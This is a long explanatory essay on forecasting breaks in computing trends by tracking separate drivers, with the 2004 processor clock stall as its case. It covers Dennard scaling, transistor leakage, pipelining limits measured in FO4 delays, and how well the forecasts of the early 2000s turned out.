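# Forecasting breaks in computing trends by tracking their separate drivers

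## What stopped in the mid-2000s and what kept growing?

Computing performance, the amount of useful work a computer completes in a given time, grew exponentially through the twentieth century. Forecasters usually plot this growth as an aggregate curve, a single series for overall progress such as benchmark scores or calculations per second per dollar. For a processor, the drivers behind the curve include the number of transistors, the operating voltage, the clock frequency, the circuit design and the number of operations performed in parallel. Progress in artificial intelligence has its own drivers, including computing power, spending, data and better algorithms. A forecaster can track each driver separately and ask which will reach its limit first. The aim is to spot a break, meaning a lasting change in a trend's growth rate, before it shows in the aggregate curve.

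The stall of processor clocks in the mid-2000s is a good test of that hope, because the records are detailed and the physics is well understood. A processor is built from transistors, which are switches in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, which computes something simple, such as whether two inputs are both 1. In each cycle of a clock signal, signals pass through a chain of gates and settle. The clock frequency is the number of cycles per second (1 gigahertz, or GHz, is a billion). Doubling the frequency makes a processor twice as fast if it still does the same work per cycle. A core is the part of a processor that fetches and carries out a sequence of instructions, and until the mid-2000s an ordinary desktop chip had one.

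### The clock and the transistor count part ways

In October 2004 Intel, the dominant maker of PC processors, cancelled a 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 that it had already postponed in July (Hachman, *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4*, 2004). Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologised for the decision to a conference crowd of 4,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*. Intel had designed the Pentium 4 for ever higher clock speeds and had planned years of marketing around them. The 3.8 GHz model would now be the company's fastest "for an indefinite period", according to Neowin's *Pentium 4 reaches the speed limit*.

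Intel's figures show how long that period lasted. The rows below for 2004 to 2008 come from Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*, and the others come from a timeline poster (Intel, 2012).

| Year | Intel processor | Clock frequency | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Pentium | 66 MHz | 3.1 million |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1.5 GHz | 42 million |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.8 GHz | 125 million |
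| 2006 | Core 2 Extreme | 2.93 GHz | 291 million |
| 2008 | Core i7-965 | 3.2 GHz | 731 million |
| 2010 | 2nd generation Core | 3.8 GHz | 1.16 billion |
| 2012 | 3rd generation Core | 2.9 GHz | 1.4 billion |

From 1993 to 2004 the clock sped up 58-fold and the transistor count grew 40-fold, so each doubled about every two years. Over the next six years the count grew another ninefold and the clock did not move. At its earlier pace it would have reached about 35 GHz by 2010. (The poster gives the speed at launch and the guide the fastest speed in a family. That could shift a row somewhat, but not by a factor of nine.)

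The gap between transistor counts and clock speeds kept widening. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* shows transistor counts still growing exponentially when AMD's Epyc server processors reached 19 billion, about 150 times the count of the 2004 Pentium 4. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* (2020) gives a clock speed of 5 GHz for a top Intel desktop chip at full boost, 1.3 times the 2004 figure.

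### A count and a rule about power

In the mid-2000s Dennard scaling failed, but Moore's law continued. Accounts of this period often conflate the two. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It doesn't cover speed or heat. Under Dennard scaling, named after the engineer Robert Dennard, power density (the power used per unit of chip area) stays constant if engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage together.

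*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a February 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, argues that Moore's law depends on Dennard scaling because a chip with ever more heat-producing transistors would eventually melt. That fits the decades before Dennard scaling stalled, but it is too strong for the years after, when transistor counts kept doubling. After the stall, chipmakers could no longer double the transistor count and raise the clock speed in the same generation at the same power.

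The reason follows from one formula. The transistors in modern processors use power mainly when they switch. The power they use in switching, known as dynamic power, is

P = activity × C × V² × f

Here activity is the share of the circuits that switch in a cycle, and f is the clock frequency. C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge a gate has to move to change the voltage on the wire it drives. V is the supply voltage, which is squared because a higher voltage both moves more charge and gives each unit of charge more energy.

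Chipmakers have typically shrunk every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ of about 1.4 per generation, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a study by a US advisory body. Since 1.4² is about 2, each transistor takes half the area and twice as many fit. Capacitance depends on the area of the charged surfaces divided by the thickness of the insulator between them. Area falls by a factor of κ² and thickness by κ, so capacitance falls by κ. Under Dennard's rule, chipmakers also cut the voltage by κ.

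The time a gate takes to switch is the charge it must move, C × V, divided by the current I. All three quantities fall by a factor of κ, so the delay does too, and the clock can run κ times faster. The energy per switch, C × V², falls by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7. But κ² times as many transistors switch κ times as often, so there are κ³ times as many switches per second and the total switching power stays the same.

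| Change per generation | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage fixed, clock rises by κ | Voltage fixed, clock frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | κ² | κ² | κ² |
| Capacitance of each | 1/κ | 1/κ | 1/κ |
| Voltage squared | 1/κ² | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | κ | κ | 1 |
| **Power density** | **1** | **κ² (about 2)** | **κ (1.4)** |

The first column is the calculation in the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012). It restates a result that Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues derived and then checked on real devices in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They took a transistor with a channel 5 micrometres long, built a version five times smaller, and measured both. The two transistors' current-voltage curves nearly coincided once current and voltage were rescaled by five. They concluded that the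 cooling problem would be "essentially unchanged" however many more circuits went onto a chip.

The middle column shows what happens when voltage stops falling and designers carry on as before. If a chip uses 100 watts, its successor of the same size uses about 200 and the one after that nearly 400. The National Research Council puts the physical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts, so a high-end desktop processor would exceed it within one generation.

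Holding clock speed constant slows the growth in power density, but the last column still shows it rising by a factor of 1.4 per generation. In practice, chipmakers could still lower the voltage a little. *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives worked figures for generations before and after the break. In the earlier generations, the number of switching events per unit of energy rose by a factor of 2.8, enough for twice as many transistors and a clock 1.4 times faster within the same power budget. In the later ones it only doubled, enough for twice as many transistors at the same clock speed. That doubling implies that voltage was still falling by about 16 percent per generation, while Dennard's rule requires 29 percent.

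Raising the frequency of an existing design was not a solution either. Nintil points out that a given circuit needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, so its power grows roughly as the cube of frequency. By that rule, Intel would have needed about 17 percent more power to go from 3.8 to 4 GHz, a 5 percent increase in speed.

### Why voltage could not keep falling

Chipmakers had departed from Dennard's rule before without any stall. Through the late 1980s and early 1990s they held supply voltage at 5 volts so that new chips would work in existing systems. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that they could do this because the industry was moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses almost no power except while switching. A CMOS processor ran on roughly a tenth of the power of its predecessor, but this was a one-time saving.

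From the mid-1990s, voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres to 1.3 volts at 0.13. Power density still rose, 30-fold according to Horowitz and colleagues, because designers doubled frequency every generation, while faster transistors alone would have raised it only 1.4 times. So by the time voltage stopped falling, chips had used up most of their spare cooling capacity.

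It stopped because of leakage. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, but below that point it does not turn off completely. The threshold acts as an energy barrier, and electrons at any temperature above absolute zero have a spread of energies, so a few always get over. The current through a switched-off transistor is approximately

I(leak) = I₀ × exp(−V(th) / (n × kT/q))

where V(th) is the threshold voltage, I₀ is a constant and n is a number around 1.3 that depends on how the transistor is built. The remaining term, kT/q, is the thermal energy of an electron expressed as a voltage. It is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and making the transistor smaller does nothing to it.

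Leakage current grows roughly tenfold for every 100-millivolt reduction in a transistor's threshold voltage. The National Research Council gives 800 millivolts as the historical starting point, at which leakage was negligible. Halving the threshold to 400 millivolts multiplies leakage by about 10,000, but it started so small that even this increase was tolerable for a long time. By the 90-nanometre generation, leakage had begun to add noticeably to the whole chip's power consumption, and the threshold voltage was falling much more slowly.

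Supply voltage had to fall more slowly once threshold voltage did. A transistor's current, and therefore its speed, depends on the gap between the two, so cutting the supply alone makes gates slower. If supply voltage had stayed at 10 volts per micrometre, the 22-nanometre chips of 2012 would have run on 0.22 volts, barely above the thresholds of around 0.18 volts that Horowitz and colleagues calculate for a fast gate at 90 nanometres. Cooling the chip would make its transistors switch off more sharply, but refrigeration usually costs more than it saves for a machine in an office or a home.

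Manufacturers can build transistors with a lower threshold voltage, but past a certain point the extra leakage wastes more power than the lower supply voltage saves. According to Horowitz and colleagues, total power at a given speed is lowest when leakage power is about 30 percent of switching power, and it changes little near that point. Designers of fast chips deliberately accepted heavy leakage because it kept total power down.

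Dennard and colleagues reported in 1974 that behaviour below the threshold voltage was the one area where their devices failed to scale. They considered lowering the temperature by κ to fix this, but rejected the idea because it would upset the rest of the scaling. They raised the problem as a concern for memory chips, which lose their stored charge through leaky transistors, and did not present it as a future limit on processor power or clock frequency. Someone reading the paper in 1974 could have learned that voltage scaling would end, but not when, or what else would stop with it.

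### What the performance curve showed

The National Research Council found that processor performance on two standard benchmark suites, which run ordinary programs, improved by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004 and more slowly after that. Supply voltage had started to depart from its trend by the 130-nanometre generation, and Intel lists its first processors of that generation under July 2001. So one driver was failing for about three years before the benchmarks showed a slowdown. The benchmark results also did not reveal why growth had slowed, so someone who saw only those results might have concluded that chip progress as a whole was ending, when the number of transistors was still doubling and manufacturers were about to use them for additional cores.

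The alternative is a chart like *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), which plots transistors, single-thread performance (the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions), clock frequency, power and number of cores as separate series. It is easy to see in hindsight where the trouble began, but it would have been harder in 2001. Voltage had stayed flat for years in the 1980s while performance kept climbing, so flat voltage alone was not a warning sign. Would someone tracking the separate series at the time have had reason to think that this pause was different, and that clock frequency would stop rising next?

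## How does processor performance split into drivers, and which ran short first?

Supply voltage affects a processor's benchmark score indirectly, by limiting how fast the clock can run within a given power budget. The clock rate depends on how quickly gates switch and how many of them a signal must cross in each clock cycle. To judge in 2001 whether flattening voltage was a warning, a forecaster would have had to write out these dependencies and work out how much growth each factor supplied.

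### Performance as a product

The speed of a processor on a given program is

performance = clock frequency × IPC × cores in useful work

IPC, or instructions per cycle, is the number of instructions a core completes in one clock cycle. The last factor counts only the cores the program keeps busy, so it stayed at 1 on single-core desktop chips. Borkar and Chien (2011), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, put the speedup from four cores at between one and four times, depending on how much of the work can run in parallel.

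The formula holds for a fixed list of instructions. *45-year CPU evolution* (Etiemble, 2018) gives a program's running time as its instruction count divided by IPC × frequency. A better compiler, or a new instruction that adds eight pairs of numbers at once, reduces the instruction count and can speed up the program with no gain in IPC or frequency. Clock speed alone can also mislead. Etiemble notes that in the late 1990s a 200 MHz MIPS R10000 ran the same programs about as fast as a 400 MHz Alpha 21164, so it must have done roughly twice as much work per cycle.

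Clock frequency splits further:

clock frequency = 1 / (FO4 delay × FO4 delays per cycle)

An inverter, the simplest gate, turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The FO4 ("fan-out of four") delay is the time one inverter needs to drive four copies of itself. Engineers use it as a unit of gate speed because when manufacturing improves, other gates speed up at about the same rate as inverters. The number of FO4 delays per cycle is the length of the longest chain of logic a signal must pass through before the next clock tick. Roughly speaking, the factory determines the FO4 delay, and the chip's designers determine how many fit in a cycle.

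*The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4* (Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, 2002) gives figures for Intel processors. In 1990 a gate delay (FO4) was about 360 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and a clock cycle took 84 of them, or 30 nanoseconds, which gives a clock frequency of 33 MHz. By 2002 gates were 8 times faster and a cycle took only 12 gate delays, a 7-fold reduction. Multiplied together, these gains give a 56-fold rise in clock frequency, close to the actual 60-fold rise.

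Logarithms turn such a product into a sum, so the growth rate of clock frequency is the rate at which gates get faster plus the rate at which the number of gate delays per cycle falls.

| Driver, 1990–2002 | Gain | Log growth per year | Share of clock growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster gates | 8× | 17.3% | 52% |
| Fewer FO4 delays per cycle | 7× | 16.2% | 48% |
| **Clock frequency** | **56×** | **33.5%** | **100%** |

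Log growth is a continuous rate, so 33.5 percent compounds to 40 percent over a full year. Expressing growth this way lets a forecaster remove one driver and see what is left. If designers had stopped shortening the cycle in 2002 while gates kept improving at the same pace, clock speed would still have risen by 19 percent a year.

Processor performance can be split in the same way. According to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), clock frequency rose by a factor of 200 and benchmark performance by a factor of 1,000 between the Intel 386 in 1986 and the Pentium 4 in 2003. The remaining factor of 5 came from more work per cycle. On a logarithmic scale, clock frequency accounted for 77 percent of the growth. A forecaster in 2001 therefore had good reason to worry more about clock frequency than about work per cycle.

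### Separating the factory from the design

A chip from 2010 outperforms one from 1990 partly because its transistors are better and partly because its designers arranged them better. Building the old design in the new factory would be the cleanest way to separate the two effects, but nobody does that for hundreds of obsolete chips. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) estimates the result instead. Its database, collected at Stanford over three decades, covers 790 processors from 17 manufacturers.

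They first put performance on one scale. The standard SPEC benchmarks changed several times between 1989 and 2006, so they averaged the score ratios of machines tested on two versions and used the result to convert old scores into 2006 equivalents. Then they multiplied each old chip's clock frequency by the ratio of its FO4 delay, a measure of gate speed, to that of the newer technology. A chip with an FO4 delay of 100 picoseconds, moved to a process with a delay of 25 picoseconds, would run at four times the clock rate.

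Main memory sped up much more slowly than processors did, so a 1990 design at four times its original clock rate would spend most of its extra cycles waiting for data. Danowitz and colleagues assumed that the chip's cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data, would quadruple in size for every doubling of the clock. That keeps the share of time lost to waiting constant, and they included the extra area and energy in the old design's totals. They ignored delays in the wires between gates, an assumption they call "slightly optimistic."

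On this accounting, faster gates and better design contributed nearly equally to the growth in performance since the 386. Design, which here includes software, improved performance about a hundredfold. As a check, the team compared their adjusted scores with Pollack's rule, an old rule of thumb that performance grows with the square root of a design's complexity (an exponent of 0.5). They found exponents of 0.46 for the core's area and 0.37 for its transistor count, so the adjusted scores behave roughly as designers would expect.

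Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as gate speeds, processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 MHz. Intel was selling 3.8 GHz chips by 2010. The difference came partly from faster circuits for operations such as addition, but mainly from pipelining, which splits the handling of each instruction into stages separated by clock ticks. The 386 had two stages, and the last main version of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty.

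Transistor count is also a product of two drivers, transistors per unit area and chip area. In the same database, it grew 16,000-fold in the 25 years after the 386, whereas shrinking features alone would have multiplied it by almost 4,000. The rest of the growth came from larger chips, which went from 103 square millimetres to as much as 296, and from designers packing transistors more tightly, until about 2005, relative to the smallest feature the factory could print. After that, packing loosened again by about a factor of two.

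Chip area could not grow for long, because a larger chip costs more and gives off more heat. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) found that Intel's processors were growing by about 25 percent per generation. The industry's shared planning document, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), assumed no further growth in area, and Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2005 that the growth had stopped. It later resumed in graphics chips. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019), which examined more than 4,000 processors and graphics chips, lists larger dies and higher power limits among the reasons that graphics chips kept getting faster. A limit on area or power therefore depends partly on how much heat and expense a product's buyers will accept.

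### Power density from the 386 to the Pentium 4

Danowitz and colleagues accounted for power, which none of the products above includes, by working through the change from the 386 to the Pentium 4. Over that change, feature size shrank by a factor of 16, voltage fell by a factor of about 4, and clock frequency rose by a factor of 200.

Capacitance per unit area rises 16-fold as features shrink, and the square of the voltage falls 16-fold, so those two changes cancel. That leaves the clock:

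16 × 200 / 4² = 200

So power density should have risen 200 times. If voltage had fallen 16 times, as Dennard's rule prescribes, its square would have fallen 256 times and power density would have risen only 12.5 times. That rise would have come entirely from designers increasing clock speed by well over 16 times. The remaining factor of 16 came from voltage falling less than the rule required. On a logarithmic scale, clock speed and voltage contributed almost equally to the increase in power density.

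Measured power density rose about 32 times, which leaves a factor of roughly 6 to explain. Danowitz and colleagues got a similar figure from a separate comparison. They calculated how much power a 386 design would need if scaled up to match each later chip's performance, and found that the real chips used about an eighth as much.

Designers had found ways to switch fewer transistors. The best known is clock gating, which cuts off the clock signal to idle parts of the chip. Horowitz and colleagues recall that before power became a serious problem, designers rarely asked whether a unit was doing useful work, so there was plenty of waste to remove. Packing transistors less densely also helped. In Borkar's data, the capacitance switching in each square millimetre grew by 30 to 35 percent per generation, rather than the 43 percent that scaling theory predicted, because new designs did not achieve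 the full doubling in logic density.

By the time Danowitz and colleagues wrote, the saving from clock gating had levelled off at about eightfold. They do not say why, but a likely reason is that a designer can switch off an idle circuit only once, and any further saving has to come from circuits that are in use. Clock gating was in this sense a one-off driver, one that adds growth only while a limited stock lasts, in this case wasted switching. Until then, it prevented much of the heat that rising clock speeds would otherwise have produced.

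### Voltage had been behind for years

Danowitz and colleagues fitted a curve to voltages from the 0.6-micrometre to the 0.13-micrometre generation and found that voltage fell with roughly the square root of feature size (the fitted exponent was 0.63). Horowitz and colleagues reported a faster fall, in direct proportion to feature size, but part of the difference comes from the starting voltage. Their trend starts from 5 volts, and manufacturers moved from 5 volts to 3.3 at around the start of this period. A line from 3.3 volts at 0.6 micrometres to the same end point, 1.3 volts at 0.13 micrometres, gives an exponent of about 0.6. Whether voltage followed Dennard's rule in the 1990s therefore depends on whether the one-time drop from 5 volts counts as part of the trend.

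The lower figure has some support from people who planned the technology. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists voltage as scaling by 0.85 per generation instead of the 0.7 the rule called for, which is close to the square root of 0.7 (0.84). Kahng describes this as using more power to gain speed. The extra voltage also protects gates against electrical noise and small manufacturing differences.

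So voltage was the first driver to fall short, but on this fit it had already been behind Dennard's schedule throughout the 1990s. Anyone who predicted a break each time voltage missed its target would have been wrong for a decade.

The slowdown in voltage scaling at the 130-nanometre generation was more serious because chips had little spare cooling capacity left by 2001. When voltage follows the square root of feature size and the clock doubles each generation, power density also doubles, before any savings from clock gating. If voltage then stops falling while the clock keeps doubling, power density rises 2.8 times per generation. Horowitz and colleagues add that voltage scaling in high-performance processors had slowed one generation earlier, at 180 nanometres. The voltage series was much more informative when combined with the power series than it was alone.

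### Pipelining as a one-off driver

A pipeline works like an assembly line. While one stage carries out an instruction, the stage before it prepares the next. Each stage ends in a latch, a small circuit that holds the result until the clock ticks. Each tick only has to last long enough for the slowest stage to finish, so shorter stages allow a faster clock.

Real World Tech's *Revisiting the FO4 Metric* illustrates this with a block of logic 100 FO4 delays long. Designers who divide it into four stages will not get equal ones, and the longest in the example takes 29 delays. Hrishikesh and colleagues estimate that each stage also adds 1.8 FO4 delays of overhead, 1.0 for the latch and 0.8 for small errors in clock timing. With that overhead included, the cycle shortens from 101.8 delays to 30.8, so four times as many stages make the clock 3.3 times as fast.

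The return gets worse as the stages get shorter, because the overhead takes up more of each cycle. An overhead of 1.8 delays is 2 percent of an 84-delay cycle but 23 percent of a 7.8-delay cycle. Long pipelines also lose more work to wrong predictions. At a branch in the program, the processor predicts which way the program will go and starts on the instructions that follow. If the prediction is wrong, it has to throw away everything in the stages behind the branch.

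Several researchers tried to work out how short a cycle could get:

- Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues (2000), in *Clock Rate versus IPC*, reasoned that a stage should be long enough to complete an addition, since the next instruction often needs the answer at once. The fastest 64-bit adder took 5.5 FO4 delays. With the latch and the time to route the result back, they judged that 8 would be difficult and that fewer might be impossible.
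- Hrishikesh and colleagues simulated a processor similar to the Alpha 21264 and varied the useful logic in each stage from 2 to 16 delays. Performance on ordinary integer programs peaked at a cycle of 7.8. They concluded that deeper pipelines could at most double the performance of such programs over existing designs.
- Kahng gave 14 to 16 delays as the practical limit for a core, given the time it needs to read its nearest cache or add two 64-bit numbers. For generating a usable clock signal at all, Kahng put the floor at 6 to 8.

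These figures make pipelining a one-off driver with a measurable stock. Agarwal and colleagues report that Intel's cycle fell from 53 FO4 delays in 1992 to 15 in 2000. The rate is ln(53/15)/8, or 0.158, which means that the cycle shortened by about 15 percent a year. The time left before it reaches a given limit is

years left = ln(current length / limit) / rate

If the number of gate delays per clock cycle keeps falling by a continuous rate of 0.158 per year from 15 in 2000, it reaches a limit of 8 after ln(15/8)/0.158, or 4.0 years. The series from Hrishikesh and colleagues, which falls from 84 delays in 1990 to 12 in 2002, gives a nearly identical rate of 0.162.

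| Limit on the cycle, in FO4 delays | Year reached, from Agarwal and colleagues' series | Year reached, from Hrishikesh and colleagues' series |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 (practical limit for a core) | about 2000 | 2000 to 2001 |
| 8 (difficult to reach) | 2004 | mid-2004 |
| 6 (lowest figure for a usable clock) | late 2005 | 2006 |

The middle row's date is close to October 2004, when Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium 4, but it deserves limited credit because the calculation was made in hindsight and the date depends on the assumed limit. Although all the inputs were in print by 2002, a reader who already knows about 2004 will naturally choose a limit of 8. A forecaster who used the practical limit would have announced the end of pipelining in 2000, when the Pentium 4 had just come out at 1.5 GHz and its fastest models were still four years away.

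The starting figure is also uncertain. Real World Tech points out that the Pentium 4 had shorter stages than the Pentium III by design, so if the Pentium III was at 15 delays, its successor should have been at around 8. But Intel engineers put the FO4 delay of their 180-nanometre process at about 25 picoseconds, so a 500-picosecond cycle at 2 GHz is 20 delays. Either the figure of 15 is wrong or Agarwal and colleagues counted differently. If the count started at 20 delays in 2001 and fell at the same rate, it would reach 8 in about 2007. Someone using this method in 2001 could therefore have estimated that pipelining had between zero and six years left, a useful range but too wide to predict a date.

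There is a bigger gap between this calculation and what happened to clock speed after 2004. Running out of pipeline depth would have removed about half of the clock's growth, leaving the 19 percent a year that came from faster gates. At that rate, clock speed would have risen from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to more than 10 GHz in 2010, but it stayed at 3.8 GHz.

Danowitz and colleagues found that gates kept getting faster with each new technology after clock frequency stalled, while designers went back to shorter pipelines with more logic in each stage. Clock frequency stays flat when gate speed and the number of gate delays per cycle rise by the same proportion. So even clock frequency combines two drivers that can push it in opposite directions. A forecaster who treated it as a single driver might have concluded after 2004 that transistors had stopped getting faster.

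Designers had a good reason to give up deep pipelines, which reduced energy efficiency more than any other design technique that Borkar and Chien compared. Chips that dropped them recovered that efficiency, and more work per cycle could then make up for some of the lost performance. The maximum number of elementary operations that Intel's processors could handle per cycle rose only from 3 to 4 between 1995 and 2013, according to Etiemble. Typical programs ran well below that maximum, though, so they had room to improve. After adjusting for clock frequency and cache size, Danowitz and colleagues found that each new generation of single cores was faster than the last, helped by changes such as moving the memory controller onto the chip.

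### How the accounting can mislead

Adding up growth rates is a safe way to describe the past but a risky way to forecast, because it encourages readers to extend each driver separately when the drivers interact. In one simulation by Hrishikesh and colleagues, which used a simpler processor that handles instructions strictly in order, cutting the useful logic per stage from 10 delays to 6 raised the clock rate by 50 percent but performance by only about 9 percent, so IPC must have fallen by 27 percent. Someone who projected the faster clock and held IPC constant would have overestimated the performance gain more than fivefold. Agarwal and colleagues called improvements in clock rate and IPC "directly antagonistic". They expected the conflict to get worse as wires became slow relative to gates, because a signal could then reach less of the chip in one cycle.

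Voltage causes a similar problem. Lowering it saves power but lengthens the FO4 delay, so an accounting that treats gate speed and voltage as independent will not get both effects right.

The shares also depend on how the analyst separates the drivers. Danowitz and colleagues credit faster gates with about half of the growth in performance. Borkar and Chien credit transistor speed with almost two of the three orders of magnitude that Intel gained over twenty years, or nearly two thirds. They compared the same design on successive manufacturing processes, so their figures probably count any tuning done while moving a design between processes as transistor speed. Two results given earlier imply a third estimate. If the clock accounted for 77 percent of growth and faster gates for 52 percent of the clock's growth, faster gates account for 40 percent of the whole. These estimates cover somewhat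 different periods, and none is plainly wrong, but they could give a forecaster quite different answers about how much growth would continue after the end of pipelining.

Danowitz and colleagues count only gate speed as the contribution of manufacturing, but design gains also depended on manufacturing. Out-of-order execution, branch prediction and large caches all need many transistors, which better factories made possible. If transistor density had stopped growing in 1990, designers could not have delivered most of their hundredfold gain, so the near-equal split does not imply that half of progress would have continued without better factories.

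The accounting also counts some software improvements as better processor design. Libquantum, a program in the SPEC 2006 benchmark, spends most of its time in a single loop, and better compilers raised its score by a factor of 18 on unchanged hardware. Some of the "single-core" scores may also include work done by other cores, because testers often left on a compiler setting that automatically spreads work across them.

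The most important weakness for forecasting is that a factor in an identity need not be a cause. The performance formula correctly shows that clock frequency stopped contributing growth in the mid-2000s, but it does not show why, because it leaves out power and voltage. The pipeline calculation has the same weakness. It gives a date near 2004 by assuming that designers would keep shortening the cycle until signals no longer had time to get through it. Designers actually turned back from shorter cycles because of power, and Danowitz and colleagues note that very short cycles were still possible and might even have given the best performance. To predict that clock frequency would level off, and not merely grow more slowly, a forecaster had to compare the performance formula with the power formula and work out which would impose a limit first.

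## Did forecasters who tracked the drivers see the clock stall coming?

By the end of 2001, chip researchers had published all the figures needed to compare the power formula with the performance formula, and two groups had made long-range forecasts from such figures. Agarwal and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, simulated in 2000 how fast a single core could become by 2014. The 2001 edition of ITRS, the industry's roadmap, contained tables that ran to 2016. Both groups tracked drivers separately. The simplest alternative was to extend the trend in overall processor performance, which had been growing by 50 to 60 percent a year.

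| | Past growth continues | Agarwal and colleagues (2000) | ITRS (2001) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-thread performance | 50 to 60% a year | at most 12.5% a year | no figure | over 50% a year until about 2004, then slower |
| Clock, 2004–05 | 4.8 GHz | 1.7 to 3.5 GHz | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Clock, 2007–08 | 13.5 GHz | 2.5 to 6 GHz | 6.7 GHz | 3.2 GHz |
| Clock, 2014–16 | 305 GHz | 5 to 13.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz | 5 GHz as late as 2020 |
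| Main limit named | none | wire delay | pipeline depth | power |

The clock speeds in the first column start from the roadmap's figure of 1.7 GHz for 2001 and double every two years, roughly the pace of the 1990s. The ranges for Agarwal and colleagues are for 2005, 2008 and 2014 and cover three assumptions about the clock. The roadmap's figures are for 2004, 2007 and 2016. The real speeds are those of Intel desktop chips.

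Tracking the drivers clearly helped. Continued doubling would have put the 2016 clock speed at about 60 times the real figure of 5 GHz, while the roadmap put it at six times. On a logarithmic scale, the roadmap's error was less than half as large. But neither group of forecasters expected the clock speed to stop rising.

### A ceiling made of wires

Agarwal and colleagues started from the wires that connect a chip's transistors. A signal travels along a wire by charging it, so the delay depends on the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. The resistance of each unit of length is

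R = ρ / (W × H)

where ρ is the resistivity of the metal, W is the wire's width and H is its height. A thinner wire therefore has a higher resistance. Its capacitance ought to fall, because it has less surface, but its neighbours also move closer, which pushes capacitance back up. The team projected wires from the 250-nanometre generation of 1997 to the 35-nanometre generation expected in 2014. For the long wires in a chip's top layers, resistance per millimetre rises 21-fold and capacitance rises by a fifth.

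Designers can reduce wire delay with repeaters, which are inverters placed along a wire to renew the signal. Repeaters make delay grow in proportion to the wire's length rather than to its square. Even with ideally placed repeaters, the delay of a 5-millimetre wire rises from 170 picoseconds to 390 over the period, while the FO4 delay falls from 90 picoseconds to 12.6. The wire's delay therefore grows from about 2 FO4 delays to about 31.

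So a signal reaches less and less of the chip in one clock cycle. At 35 nanometres, it reaches 1.4 percent of the chip's area in a cycle of 16 FO4 delays and less than 0.4 percent in a cycle of 8. This is a problem for the parts of a core that hold a lot of information and that almost every instruction needs, such as the cache. Designers can keep these parts at full size and let each access take more cycles, which the team called pipeline scaling. Or they can shrink them until an access takes about as many cycles as before, which the team called capacity scaling.

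The team simulated both strategies on a core similar to the Alpha 21264, running 18 standard benchmark programs. They repeated this for seven generations of technology and three clocks. The conservative clock had a cycle of 16 FO4 delays and the aggressive one had 8. The third followed the industry's 1999 roadmap, which implied a cycle of fewer than 6 delays by the end, a rate the team thought "highly unlikely." These are the results for 2014:

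| Clock assumption | Clock in 2014 | IPC, pipeline scaling | IPC, capacity scaling | Speedup since 1997, pipeline scaling | Speedup since 1997, capacity scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 FO4 delays | 5.0 GHz | 1.06 | 1.30 | 6.04 | 7.38 |
| 8 FO4 delays | 9.9 GHz | 0.63 | 0.63 | 7.16 | 7.21 |
| 1999 roadmap | 13.5 GHz | 0.48 | 0.45 | 7.46 | 6.95 |

From top to bottom the clock nearly triples, but performance barely changes, because IPC falls by almost as much as the clock rises. This made the forecast fairly robust, since it didn't depend on the clock speed that designers chose. Agarwal and colleagues put the largest possible gain over the 17 years at 7.4 times, or 12.5 percent a year, whereas growth of 55 percent a year would have produced a gain of 1,720 times. They considered their estimate generous, because they ignored latch overhead and assumed that designers could pipeline every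 part of the core perfectly.

### Right direction, wrong ceiling, wrong cause

Real processors exceeded this limit before the slowdown began. At the 50 percent a year that the National Research Council reports up to 2004, performance would have grown 17-fold in the seven years from 1997, more than twice the growth that Agarwal and colleagues had allowed for the whole period to 2014. Part of the gap arises because they held the basic design of the core fixed, whereas real scores also rose through better designs and compilers. The National Research Council describes the gains after 2004 as "poorer" without giving a rate, so its account supports the forecast of a slowdown but can't confirm the rate of 12.5 percent a year.

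Their clock speeds were also too low at first. At 16 FO4 delays they had 1.3 GHz for 2002, but chipmakers were already reaching 2.1 GHz in 2001, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). The comparison with Intel's chips runs as follows:

| Forecast at 16 FO4 delays | Intel chip closest in date | Real speed divided by forecast |
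|---|---|---|
| 1.7 GHz (2005) | 3.8 GHz (2004) | 2.2 |
| 2.5 GHz (2008) | 3.2 GHz (2008) | 1.3 |
| 3.5 GHz (2011) | 3.8 GHz (2010) | 1.1 |

In the last row, the forecast is close to the real clock speed only because the two lines were crossing. The forecast was rising by 12 percent a year while the real speed stayed flat, so the match should not be counted as a success.

The early shortfall probably comes from one input, the FO4 delay. Agarwal and colleagues estimated it as 360 picoseconds per micrometre of gate length, which gives 65 picoseconds at 180 nanometres, while Intel's own figure was about 25. The same estimate would explain their surprising count of 15 delays per cycle for the Pentium III, because a 1 GHz chip's cycle lasts 1,000 picoseconds, or about 15 delays of 65 picoseconds. An error of this kind lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

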